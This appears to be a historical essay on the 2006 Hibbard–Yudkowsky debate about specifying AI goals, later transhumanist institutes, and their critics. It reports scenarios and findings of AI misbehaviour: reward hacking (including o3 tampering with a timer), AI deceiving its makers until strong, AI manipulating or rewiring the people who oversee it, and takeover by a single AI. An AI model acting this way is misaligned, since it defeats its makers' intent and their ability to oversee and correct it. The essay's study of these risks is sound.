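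He used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for inferring what an AI would do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean it would want to. He accused both optimists and pessimists of this error, since an AI able to cure diseases or wipe out humanity might not want to.

He then divided failures into two overlapping kinds. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build what they intended, but it is the wrong thing. His example was a programmer who makes an AI install communism, libertarianism or some other favourite system. If the programmer has fixed the policy instead of the purpose, the AI will keep installing the system even after learning that it makes people miserable. In a technical failure, the program does something other than what its makers believe it does. He needed a published example of this and chose Hibbard.

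### Hibbard's proposal and the story of the tanks

Hibbard had published the proposal in 2001 in *Computer Graphics*, a periodical of the computing society ACM. He wanted to give intelligent machines emotions instead of laws like Asimov's. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more powerful machines, as the basis for rewarding them. The more powerful machines would also learn to predict human happiness so they could choose actions that increased it. Hibbard called the resulting attitude unconditional love for all humans.

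Yudkowsky answered with a story about the US Army. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half without error. The Pentagon ran its own tests, found that the network did no better than chance, and soon returned it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

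Nobody has found a report of this project. Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote to the published chapter that the story might be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand account. After he reprinted part of the chapter as "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" in a 2012 collection, the philosopher Colin Allen wrote in a response that he remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier, which dates it to the 1980s at the latest. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin has claimed to be its source. He said that a speaker at a meeting in Los Angeles in about the 1960s described a network that could detect tanks, and that he suggested it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. In his version, the tanks were in the sunny picture and there was no Pentagon test. If he was right, the story began as a question from the audience, which people later retold as something that had happened.

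The error it describes is still possible, and Yudkowsky noted that engineers have to guard against it. He then asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category, and whether, if a superintelligence had such a network built into it, the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

### Hibbard's objections and Yudkowsky's first reply

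Hibbard replied on 5 June with three objections. First, he had never said that his machines would use neural networks like the army's, and he thought Yudkowsky had confused his idea with another one and then explained how the other one failed. Second, he thought it absurd that a superintelligence could mistake a molecular smiley face for a person, since anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition better than a human's. Third, he had changed his proposal in a 2004 paper, replacing the permanent recogniser with two learning processes. One would keep learning what human happiness was, with people's agreement as its reward, and the other would learn how to act, with happiness as its reward. He asked Yudkowsky to criticise his newer work.

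The next day Yudkowsky began by explaining why he had singled out Hibbard when other researchers had made similar mistakes. The book's editors wanted him to quote specific people who held the views he was attacking. He felt he could not quote most of them, because they had made their arguments only in conversation or on email lists, and people do not expect an email written in half an hour to meet the standard of a journal article. He had therefore looked for a journal article that contained the idea, and found Hibbard's.

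This was considerate towards the people who had only written emails, but hard on Hibbard, who had published. It also hid much of the debate. In a draft dated 31 August, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that as far as he could tell there were "no existing major works to cite" on the global risks of AI. That may have been true of books and papers, but anyone who relied on his references would not have learned that people had been arguing with him about the subject on public lists for years.

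Yudkowsky said that the tank story illustrated a general problem with learning from labelled examples, and that Hibbard could not escape it by promising a better algorithm that he had not described. Even a neural network the size of a galaxy, he said, could have learned the same wrong lesson from the same photographs. He argued that a superintelligence would not notice and correct the error either, because its makers do not hand it the code to inspect and return if faulty, since "the AI *is* the code". He saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 proposals, and wanted to keep the older passage because outsiders could understand it.

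He offered to add a footnote linking to any response Hibbard wrote, and asked the lists' members what they thought was fair. He admitted he would dislike seeing *Creating Friendly AI* quoted as an example of what not to do, but said it was a legitimate one. Six days later, he could not think of any positive proposal in the book that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result in probability theory that he had worked out independently. He thought some of its criticisms of other methods still held.

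### How a measure can fit every example and still fail

In his message of 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. A computer can easily tell two pictures apart by checking whether they are identical, but deciding which pictures belong together is much harder because the pictures themselves do not contain the answer.

A small example shows the difficulty. If a picture is made of three squares, each black or white, there are 2³, or 8, possible pictures and 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. If a teacher labels five of the pictures, eight of the 256 ways match all five labels, one for each possible labelling of the other three pictures. Each unlabelled picture is a smile in exactly four of those eight.

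*Magical Categories*, a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky that continued the dispute, calculates that a black-and-white image 256 squares on each side has 65,536 squares, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images. The number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 to the power of that number. No collection of examples could narrow these down to one. A learning program settles on a rule only because its design favors some rules over others, and the rules it favors may not be the ones its makers would choose.

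Testing the program on new examples helps only up to a point. If the army's network had merely memorised its training photographs, it would have had to guess on the other hundred and would have got about half right. The chance of guessing all hundred correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the test showed that the network had learned something general, but not what it had learned. "Contains a tank" and "has a cloudy sky" gave the same answer for all 200 photographs, and would have given different answers only for other kinds of photograph, such as one of a tank in the sun.

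Yudkowsky's example of 12 June has the same structure. He imagined an AI that learns from 15 labelled items while it is weak and meets 18 new ones after it becomes superintelligent.

| When the AI meets them | Items | The rule its makers wanted | Another rule that fits the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 3 human smiles | Yes | Yes |
| In training | 12 animals, boats and cars | No | No |
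| Later | 2 human smiles | Yes | Yes |
| Later | 3 tiny smiley faces | No | Yes |
| Later | 13 animals, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | No | No |

The danger grows with the AI's power, because a more powerful AI encounters situations that its training did not cover. A weak AI can obtain smiles only by pleasing people, so the two rules lead it to act in the same way and its makers see nothing wrong. Once it can manufacture objects atom by atom, it can satisfy the second rule much more easily by making a vast number of smiley faces. Its makers can still frown at it, but the smiley faces far outweigh their frowns.

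### Intelligence, friendliness and human agreement

On 7 June, Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky to choose between two claims about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial which actions bring it reward. Either such a system could not become intelligent, and so was no threat, or it could become intelligent but would not be friendly. Hibbard thought the smiley-face example was a cheat because it required a machine intelligent enough to rule the galaxy but too stupid to recognize a person. He now rejected permanently built-in recognition, though he was not sure that it would always end badly.

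He also listed six conditions for a fairer test. The machine would recognise people and their emotions as well as any human and keep relearning how to do so. It would average people's happiness, give more weight to unhappiness, and understand what made each person happy in the long term and how people affected one another. It would also count the dead as being as unhappy as possible. Without this last condition, the machine could raise the average by killing unhappy people. For example, if happiness runs from −10 to 10 and two people score 6 and −4, the average is 1. Killing the unhappy person would raise the average to 6 if the dead were ignored, but lower it to −2 if they counted as −10.

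At the end of the message, Hibbard said that extropy-chat had been rejecting all his recent posts and asked someone to forward this one. Unless someone did, its subscribers knew his case only from the lines Yudkowsky quoted.

Powell thought the six conditions failed at once. He wrote on SL4 that the machine would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on, and mentioned *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel about an all-powerful computer. Hibbard answered on 8 June that he meant long-term satisfaction with life, which people recognise in those who have love, meaningful work and good conversation. Since the machine would recognise it too, he asked why it would do something to people that Powell could plainly see they would not want. Powell replied that he would refrain because he cared about what people said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine cared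 only about what made them happy.

Hibbard answered that speech is an important part of how people express emotion, so the machine would take it into account. But the machine would then treat a person's refusal of an operation only as evidence about their happiness, and would have no reason to respect it if it calculated that they would be more satisfied afterward.

Yudkowsky dismissed the six conditions as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He also thought the 2004 design only moved the problem. If the machine learned what happiness was from people's agreement, it would need a way to recognise agreement, and it might fill the galaxy with tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!"

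In his last message, sent on 15 June, Hibbard explained that reinforcement learning describes a problem that many different algorithms might solve. He counted evolution as an example, because survival rewards some mutations, and science as another, because successful predictions reward some theories. The failure of one kind of neural network therefore proved nothing about the other algorithms. His main new argument was that people classify things in much the same way, which is how they know what others mean, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do the same. It would learn that a molecular smiley face is not a human being, because almost everybody agrees on that.

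This was his best point, because a machine that can ask people about new cases does not have to guess from old ones, as it would with only the 15 labelled items. When first shown a molecular smiley face, it could ask about it, and people would say no. The argument works as long as the machine cannot change the people it asks. A more powerful machine could frighten, drug or rebuild them to get the answers it was looking for. Yudkowsky gave a similar example in his August draft, of an AI that tries to satisfy its programmers and does so by rewriting their brains.

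The charge of contradiction is weaker, as Hibbard's own example of evolution shows. People who use contraception know that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to children, and they still want the pleasure. In the same way, a machine could know exactly what its makers meant by happiness and still pursue whatever its training had led it to value. Hibbard was right, however, that Yudkowsky had shown only that such a failure was possible, not that every system based on reinforcement learning would fail. A cartoonish example also made it easy to think that the problem was stupidity.

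They also disagreed about how much assurance was enough. Hibbard did not believe anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly forever, so he thought a design more likely to be friendly was about as good as people would get. Still, he said he would intervene if somebody tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

### Hanson's doubt about a single powerful AI

The smiley-face scenario also needs an AI that becomes more powerful than everyone who might stop it. Yudkowsky thought this could happen suddenly, because a tiny difference in an AI's ability could make an enormous difference to how far it improves itself. He compared the process with the first nuclear reactor. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement sets off a chain of about 1,700 before the process dies out, but if the average is 1.0006, the chain can grow without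 limit.

Hanson thought the chapter on biases was excellent, but on 10 June he wrote that this part of the other chapter relied almost entirely on intuition. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI could rewrite its own code from scratch, whereas people cannot rewrite their brains. Hanson replied that the code is only one part of the system that lets an AI improve, just as genes are only one part of natural selection. He said that every part of such a system can change in principle, but some are always harder to change than others.

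He offered a general rule in place of the intuition. Where knowledge accumulates in many small pieces that fit together, growth happens in the largest group that can share them. Animals share genes within a species, so one family's improvements are small beside those it receives from the rest. People share ideas through language and trade, so the same is true of any small group of inventors. An AI would normally be able to trade and share too, making it one more member of a growing economy. To pull ahead alone, it would need both a far better way of producing knowledge and a way of sharing within itself that was enormously easier than sharing with others. A modest advantage would not be enough, since a person already shares ideas within their own head much more easily than with other people, yet most innovation comes from ideas people exchange.

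Hanson's strongest objection was that an argument was missing, since the reactor example shows that thresholds exist in physics but not that intelligence has one. But he drew his own rule from groups whose members were about equally capable, and Yudkowsky expected that to change. The two returned to the question on a blog in 2008. In a story later included in a book of the debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improved one another until it was ready to take over most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

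### The published chapter and what followed

The 2008 volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic kept the passage Hibbard had objected to. The quotation from his 2001 paper still opens the example of technical failure, and the question about the galaxy has the same wording he quoted on 5 June. Hibbard did get his footnote, in which Yudkowsky says that Hibbard disputes the comparison with the tanks. The August draft also links to both men's replies and briefly describes the 2004 design. Yudkowsky thanked thirteen people for comments in that draft, including Hibbard, Hanson, Goertzel, Baum and Michael Wilson, so the lists did help to shape the text. The published introduction omits the remark about having no major works to cite.

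*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique, points out that Yudkowsky's question about smiley faces was not rhetorical, because he went on to answer yes. His answer was a little more careful than that, since he wrote that a superintelligent AI "may be able to" satisfy its built-in measure by tiling the galaxy.

In the public reply cited in the footnote, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". He said that face recognition systems could already identify people in surveillance video, and that even simple networks could learn to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* that this missed his point. Whether something counts as a smile depends on what a person wants the category for. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. Hibbard found it obvious that a molecular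 smiley face did not count because he knew what he wanted his machine to do, but the training examples did not contain that knowledge. Even a machine that recognized human smiles perfectly might fix people's faces in permanent smiles and start making copies.

One commenter on the post added that an AI trying to produce as many smiles as possible would gain almost nothing from the few it could get by pleasing its programmers. Its main reason to behave well while weak would be to deceive them until it was strong.

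Allen saw little practical value in the chapter. In 2012 he compared its advice to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high" and complained that Yudkowsky had cited nothing more recent than 2004, although others had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines.

Hibbard kept working on the problem and came closer to Yudkowsky's way of describing it. By 2012 he was writing about agents that might deceive themselves by interfering with their own source of reward. He proposed that an agent should first learn a model of the world, then use that model to judge what was really happening instead of relying on the signals it received. Such an agent would gain nothing by covering its cameras with pictures of happy people. Some of the old difficulty remained, because its designers would still have to specify which parts of the model counted as people and as happiness. Hibbard also kept his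 political concerns. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, a reader asked whether a "1% machine" meant one that served the most powerful 1% of humanity, and was told that it did.

Studies of reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its makers did not intend, have since given each man some support. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the timer instead of making a program faster. When METR asked the model ten times whether the user wanted this, it answered no every time. Hibbard was right that a capable machine would understand such distinctions, and Yudkowsky that understanding them would not be enough to make it act on them. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that a model which had learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive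 and to sabotage work in other settings. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour did not appear. The same rewards had led to different behaviour, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but a fairly simple change to the training had made a large difference, which is closer to Hibbard's view.

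## What later groups took from the lists, and how far it can be shown

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued in 2006 about a kind of failure that AI companies now study as reward hacking, but this does not show that anyone at those companies had read their messages. Two people can reach an idea separately or take it from the same older book. To show that a later writer took something from the lists, a historian needs a dated citation of a message, testimony from someone who was there, or distinctive wording that appeared on a list before it appeared elsewhere.

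Citations, recollections and shared wording can all mislead. Writers leave out citations, as Yudkowsky did with arguments he knew only from emails. Witnesses often speak decades later and may want the lists to have mattered. Shared wording is evidence of a list's influence only if the wording began there. A later writer who uses "singularity" may have taken the word straight from Vinge, whereas "Crocker's Rules" was the subject line of an Extropians thread in 1999 and now has its own page on LessWrong's wiki.

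Checking wording has become fairly easy, since anyone can search the archive behind *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* for the first use of a phrase. But the archive has gaps, so the earliest surviving use may not be the first.

### From the lists to institutes and blogs

It is easiest to document where people went.

| Person | Lists | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Anissimov | SL4 | Advocacy director of the Singularity Institute from April 2004 |
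| Nick Bostrom | Extropians | Founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005; contributed to Overcoming Bias |
| Anders Sandberg | Extropians | Early researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute; contributed to Overcoming Bias |
| Robin Hanson | Extropians | Started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006 |
| Hal Finney | Extropians | Contributed to Overcoming Bias |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropians and SL4 | Research fellow at the Singularity Institute; wrote much of Overcoming Bias; started LessWrong in 2009 |
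| Wei Dai | Extropians, SL4 and his own "everything" list | Wrote on LessWrong |

In Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom says that when he set up his institute at Oxford, he was looking for "brainpower especially" and for people willing to work on questions that had no established method. One of his first hires was Sandberg, a fellow Swede and Extropian. It is unclear whether the list had anything to do with the choice, because Sandberg was a neuroscientist who wrote on almost everything and would have suited the job anyway.

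AI was not the institute's main subject at first. According to *End of the Future of Humanity*, a critical article from the Center for Genetics and Society, AI safety and governance became one of its signature topics in about 2010, which brought more funding and a higher profile. The article takes that date from the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an oral history that Sandberg warned would be neither unbiased nor complete. Bostrom had announced his paper on existential risks to the Extropians in 2001, and its abstract mentioned machine intelligence. His time on the list may help explain why he cared about the subject, but not why his institute made it a priority when it did.

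Both old list members and new people wrote for Overcoming Bias. An early copy of the blog, which the *Timeline of the rationality community* cites, names 21 contributors. At least six had written on the lists: Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Finney, Sandberg and Lee Corbin. The others included Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, economists who studied prediction markets, and the philosopher Michael Huemer.

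Yudkowsky started LessWrong with his own posts from Overcoming Bias and recruited some of its users through SL4. According to the LessWrong Wiki, he was frustrated that SL4's members didn't think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and went largely quiet on the list to work on AI. When that work also went slowly, he decided to teach people to reason better first. This order of events is plausible, but the quiet period is hard to date, because he was still sending SL4 long messages in late August 2006, less than three months before Overcoming Bias opened.

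Most people who came later had no connection with the lists. From 2010 to 2015, Yudkowsky published a serial novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, whose Harry is a scientifically minded prodigy. By 2013, a quarter of respondents to a LessWrong survey had found the site through the novel.

### Nine donors and an Oxford benefactor

In his bulletin to SL4 of 18 May 2004, Emerson asked for money to pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary". The institute first wanted major donors to pledge a total of $10,000. It would then give everyone else ninety days to donate and use the pledges to match their gifts, for a possible total of $20,000. Jason Joachim had already pledged $2,000.

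Emerson also listed the donors for March and April and the amounts they gave. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Five people gave between $10 and $150 a month, and two others gave $200 each. If the monthly donors paid in both months, the institute received $9,160 from nine people, about three-quarters of it from Evans.

One of the $200 donors was Michael Wilson, who argued on SL4 that autumn about evolution and the loss of human values. At least some of the money therefore came from the mailing list's participants. But the donor names don't show how each person first heard of the institute, and all nine had given before the bulletin went out.

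Emerson also thanked nine volunteers, including Anissimov, and singled out Christian Rovner for making progress every week for eight weeks. Volunteers met in a chat room on Sunday evenings, and their time may have mattered as much as money in such a small organisation. The institute was also recruiting programmers for a project. It had promised not to start the project until somebody proved that the result would be good for all of humanity.

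Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had a much richer patron. In 2005 James Martin, a writer on computing and technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it funded the institute, enough for a few people for three years. *the misfit prodigy*, a chapter about Bostrom, repeats a story that Bostrom impressed Martin by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. If the story is true, ideas that Bostrom had discussed with the Extropians helped to bring in the money, although Martin was not an Extropian.

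The Singularity Institute also came to depend on people from outside the lists. When the institute asked donors who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first heard of it, four named the Harry Potter novel. In August 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, gave the institute $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed. The grant was about 55 times what the institute had received in March and April 2004.

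### How SL4 emptied

The blogs drew writers away from SL4. One former subscriber recalled in 2011 that he had posted his ideas in comments on Overcoming Bias because he thought many of the people he wanted to reach would not bother to join a mailing list. But Overcoming Bias opened only about three months after Yudkowsky banned Loosemore, so it is hard to tell how many people left for a better forum and how many left in disgust.

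On 13 March 2011, Gwern Branwen suggested formally closing the SL4 list. He got few replies, and they disagreed. That spring he sent a second message comparing SL4 with extropy-chat, Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and discussion of the Harry Potter novel, and found LessWrong about a thousand times as active as SL4. He promised to stay for another month and then unsubscribed, reporting that only spam had arrived since his second message.

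Gwern found a thousandfold difference, but he was comparing a site near its peak with a list near its end. He also measured activity, even though SL4 had never tried to attract many messages.

In *Online Community Aging* (2011), the programmer Jeff Kaufman plotted SL4's monthly posts beside those of three other declining lists, including one for contra dancers in Boston and one about diversity among users of the programming language Python. All four had much less discussion than before, but none had stopped entirely. Kaufman thought lists could survive like this because their messages still arrive after people have stopped reading regularly, so an interesting one can still get an answer. His graphs show that a list could decline in much the same way without a quarrel about superintelligence, but not how common this was, because he chose lists he already knew were in decline.

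### What open comments and votes changed

SL4's moderators worried about every message because each one took up every subscriber's time. Blogs removed much of that problem. On Overcoming Bias, a few contributors wrote the posts, anyone could comment without joining, and readers could ignore the comments.

LessWrong let its readers write posts too, and added threaded comments and votes. A test version was running by 26 February 2009. According to an announcement that day, the organisers wanted to see how threading and voting would affect the tone of the comments.

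Voting limited the time readers lost to a poor contribution. If a comment started at zero and its first four readers each spent a minute on it and voted it down, it would take up four minutes of readers' time in total before LessWrong hid it from the default view. A similar message on SL4 would take up more than three hours. Beginners could also ask a question without sending it to everybody.

Users could also abuse voting. In July 2014 LessWrong banned a user called Eugine_Nier for harassing others by downvoting their comments in bulk. He apparently returned under another name by December. The site banned a second user for retaliatory voting a year later, and on 1 December 2016 it temporarily turned off downvoting. Voting let any persistent user abuse a power that only moderators had held on SL4, and LessWrong still needed a moderator to stop the abuse.

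LessWrong kept SL4's interest in careful argument but at first dropped its main subject. When the site opened, it banned discussion of the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI. The *Timeline of the rationality community* lists this ban among the events it has yet to cover. New readers could therefore learn the style of discussion before they met the views about AI that had shaped it.

### Arguments that were older than the lists

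Some texts continued arguments from the lists. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky used Overcoming Bias to resume their June 2006 disagreement about the idea of a single, suddenly powerful AI. The connection is not in doubt, because the same two people argued in both places and the dates are known.

Broader ideas are much harder to trace, because people outside the lists had already published many of them.

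| Idea | Writer | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth | Samuel Butler | 1863 |
| A machine that can design better machines could set off a rapid growth of intelligence | I. J. Good | 1959 |
| Rival countries could race to build a superhuman machine and end up under one authority | Maxwell Cade | 1966 |
| Turning the machine off might not work, so its motives matter | I. J. Good | 1970 |
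| A perfectly safe robot would need exact knowledge of everything people want | Laszlo Versenyi | 1974 |
| Dangerous AI might still be worth building quickly, as protection against other dangers | Hans Moravec | 1988 |
| People could not keep a superhuman machine confined | Vernor Vinge | 1993 |

The philosopher Versenyi came especially close to the problem that Hibbard and Yudkowsky discussed 32 years later. He thought that an order not to harm people would be useless unless the robot also knew what would harm them in every situation. He concluded that only a machine built exactly like a person could obey such an order as well as a person, and that it would not be much use as a robot.

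The lists' members knew some of this work. Moravec's book was on the Extropians' reading list in 1996, and the *Transhumanist FAQ* credited Vinge with two meanings of "singularity". In these cases, members used the lists to pass on ideas they had read elsewhere.

Concern about human extinction has a history separate from the lists. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a nuclear war could prevent the lives of hundreds of trillions of future people. A year later, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of humanity, because it would also destroy the future. Bostrom's 2002 paper centres on the same moral argument. In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan traces the idea of human extinction from the Enlightenment onward.

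### What participants and admirers have claimed

The broadest claim comes from *The AI Doomers*, an episode of the podcast The Last Invention broadcast on 6 November 2025. A speaker traces ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence and AI risk to the Extropians, saying that "all of this stuff descends from" them. This is wrong about the technology. Researchers had been working on neural networks for decades before the first issue of *Extropy*, and Good had written about self-improving machines before More and Bell were born. The claim is more defensible if limited to a few prominent people who warn of AI risk, above all Yudkowsky.

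In *A double feature on the Extropians* (June 2023), Maxwell Tabarrok claimed that the list had anticipated much of the current debate about AI, and the dated messages support him. He also claimed that the Extropians influence much of today's online intellectual culture, especially effective altruism and the rationalist community around LessWrong. The careers of Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky support this second claim, but the messages of 1996 do not support it by themselves, because a researcher in 2023 could have arrived at the same argument independently.

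More thinks the list achieved a great deal. Roots of Progress, a newsletter about the history and philosophy of progress, had described an impression that the Extropians broke up "without directly accomplishing much". More replied in a comment that people from the community had created Bitcoin and developed AI and neural networks, and that most of current transhumanism grew out of the community. He also said that the novelist Charles Stross had credited years of reading the list for the many ideas in *Accelerando*.

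A reader could easily check the claim about Stross by asking him or comparing the novel with the archive. The claim about Bitcoin goes beyond the evidence. Finney and Wei Dai were both early figures in digital money, but nobody has established who wrote under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, has an obvious interest in its reputation, so his testimony is valuable on who belonged to the list but weaker on the list's influence.

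The institutes have made similar claims for themselves. In its farewell statement, the Future of Humanity Institute said that it had inspired a "vibrant ecosystem" of organisations, and that AI companies and government agencies now worked on subjects that had once been marginal even in a single philosophy department. If the Extropians influenced Bostrom and Bostrom's institute influenced governments, then the Extropians indirectly had some influence on governments. But each step also had other causes, including the work of people who joined along the way, so the list can't be credited with the whole result.

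List members also passed on differing views of AI. In 2010 Goertzel set out the Singularity Institute's argument as he understood it: an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very quickly and probably become one of the many kinds of mind that would not keep people around. He thought the reasoning sound "if you accept the premises", but he rejected them. Both he and Yudkowsky were SL4 regulars, so someone who brought either man's view to an AI project would have been following a regular on the list.

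### Carrico's criticism and the replies of 2007

Critics have also thought the lists' ideas influential, and regretted that influence. Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who taught at Berkeley, spent much of the autumn of 2007 attacking what he called "superlative" talk about technology. The physicist Richard Jones borrowed the term in a blog post, *We will have the power of the gods*. In such talk, he argued, a writer starts with a real technology, such as nanotechnology or AI, skips the problems it might cause soon, and goes straight to the most extreme things it might do.

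Carrico did not deny that technology could change the world enormously. In *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)*, his 7 September 2007 reply to Anissimov, he objected that superlative writers preferred an idealised distant future to present problems, gave technology a religious significance, and identified with a particular future instead of debating it with others. He thought this attracted lonely people, believers in unrestricted markets and would-be technocrats.

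Anissimov answered that ending poverty, neglected diseases and militarism would take both political and technical solutions. Carrico replied that the technical means of ending poverty already existed and that greed and short-sightedness stood in the way. A commenter illustrated Carrico's point well with the example of some enthusiasts who expected nanotechnology to end water shortages by covering deserts with solar panels and using the power to remove salt from seawater. But shortages are largely a political and economic problem, and the enthusiasts ignored what their plan would do to the deserts and the sea.

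Another commenter accepted that the world was messy but pointed out that no law prevents a political problem from having a technical solution. He wanted to examine each case separately, and asked Carrico to explain why predictions of superhuman AI were false. So far, Carrico had explained only why believing them would be harmful if they were false. Carrico refused, writing that "Ridicule is a perfectly appropriate response to the ridiculous", and advised people worried about AI to worry about real malicious software instead.

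In *Still More on Superlativity* (28 September 2007), Carrico responded to Nick Tarleton's objection that AI and molecular nanotechnology might let a small group achieve its goals largely by itself, whatever the rest of society wanted. Carrico doubted that a marginal subculture could bring about its preferred future through its own efforts. This was their most important disagreement. If Tarleton was right, the public might have no say after the technology arrived, so anyone who cared about democracy as much as Carrico did had a strong reason to discuss it beforehand.

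Anissimov suggested in October that such technologies got attention because many educated people found the arguments persuasive. In *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* (2007), Carrico agreed that these people were educated, but added that they were also privileged and mostly white men from North America and Europe, which made it easy for them to identify with those already in power. Three days later, in the post *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007), he compared belief in godlike technology with theologians' difficulties over an all-powerful God.

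A pseudonymous commenter called "Utilitarian" gave Carrico the fullest answer that month. He agreed that talk of immortality was unrealistic, that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglected politics, and that Goertzel and others had made absurd predictions about how soon they could build an AI. But he argued that critics still had to examine the arguments despite the similarity to religion, because people could also compare environmentalism or socialism to religion. He wanted a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions, like those conducted for climate science, and offered to help pay for it.

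A critic in the same discussion recalled that in 2004 Michael Wilson told SL4 he "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI, and that nobody on the list seemed to find this outrageous. The critic was writing from memory and did not look up the message. "Utilitarian" agreed that Wilson's chance of success had been practically zero, but thought a large, serious project would be different.

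Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist, published a defence of superlativity in November. He argued that since nothing is supernatural, bodies and minds are machines that people could eventually understand and copy. He expected mind uploading by the end of this century or during the next, too late for himself, so he had signed up for cryonics, reasoning that any chance is better than none. In a reply published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded, Carrico accepted that nothing is supernatural but denied that this made everything a machine. He pointed out that information always needs a physical carrier, so it is unclear what it would mean for a person to leave the brain and continue in a computer. He also complained, with some justification, that Prisco had not answered his charges about politics.

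More than a year later, the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon proposed a compromise in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009). He agreed that superlative thinking was nonsensical and harmful, but did not think transhumanism needed it. Carrico had suggested that without it, transhumanism would be only ordinary support for universal health care and personal choice.

Now that some of the world's largest companies are trying to build superhuman AI, Carrico's refusal to discuss whether it was possible looks worse, but his questions about who would control it and profit from it look better. He was less clear about how much influence transhumanists had. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he complained of their "disproportionate and deranging influence" on debates about technology. Elsewhere he called their beliefs marginal, and said they interested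 him mainly as an extreme version of what business and government already believed about progress. *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013), an academic article, treats mainstream and superlative futurism together. If he was right about the resemblance, technology executives and Extropians may sound alike because they drew on the same older faith in progress, even if the executives never read the list.

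### Eugenics, human worth and the later critics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, who had found Bostrom's old email, made a stronger historical claim in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as overlapping movements with shared origins. On its page about the paper, Gebru's institute, DAIR, asks how artificial general intelligence became such a dominant goal. Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation comes from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that eugenicists' contempt for people they considered inferior survives among those building AI. They also argue that engineers cannot properly test a system with no defined purpose, and should build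 systems for specific tasks instead.

According to Globaia's summary, Gebru and Torres cite mailing list messages as part of their evidence, including some from 1996 in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and others in which members worried that the media would call transhumanists neo-eugenicists, racists or neo-Nazis. The summary also quotes a 1998 definition by More that puts intelligence first among the qualities that make up extropy. For a critic concerned with human worth, the central issue is that a movement that measures progress by intelligence can easily come to value people by it too.

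In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker covers many of the same people. He argues that Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence and space colonies rest on poor science and give very rich people a flattering reason to ignore present problems. His criticism is close to Carrico's, but it is aimed at billionaires rather than the bloggers and subscribers of 2007.

The 1996 messages, like Bostrom's email, prove that some members held or tolerated racist views. They do not show how common such views were among about 2,000 authors, or that such views affected decisions at AI companies 25 years later. The messages about the media are also ambiguous, since people may fear a label because it fits or because they think it unfair. A historian could make the case much stronger with testimony from the companies' founders or early documents that cite these writers.

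Transhumanism is also connected to eugenics independently of the lists. Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres can therefore be right about transhumanism's origins even if the Extropians had little effect on the AI industry.

Their argument is weakest on politics. Most Extropians wanted far less government, but Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop AI development by force if necessary, while More opposes him. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, answers that enthusiasts and "doomers" have a common origin. That helps explain why both expect superintelligence to decide humanity's whole future, already a common assumption on SL4, but not why one side wants to build it and the other wants to ban it.

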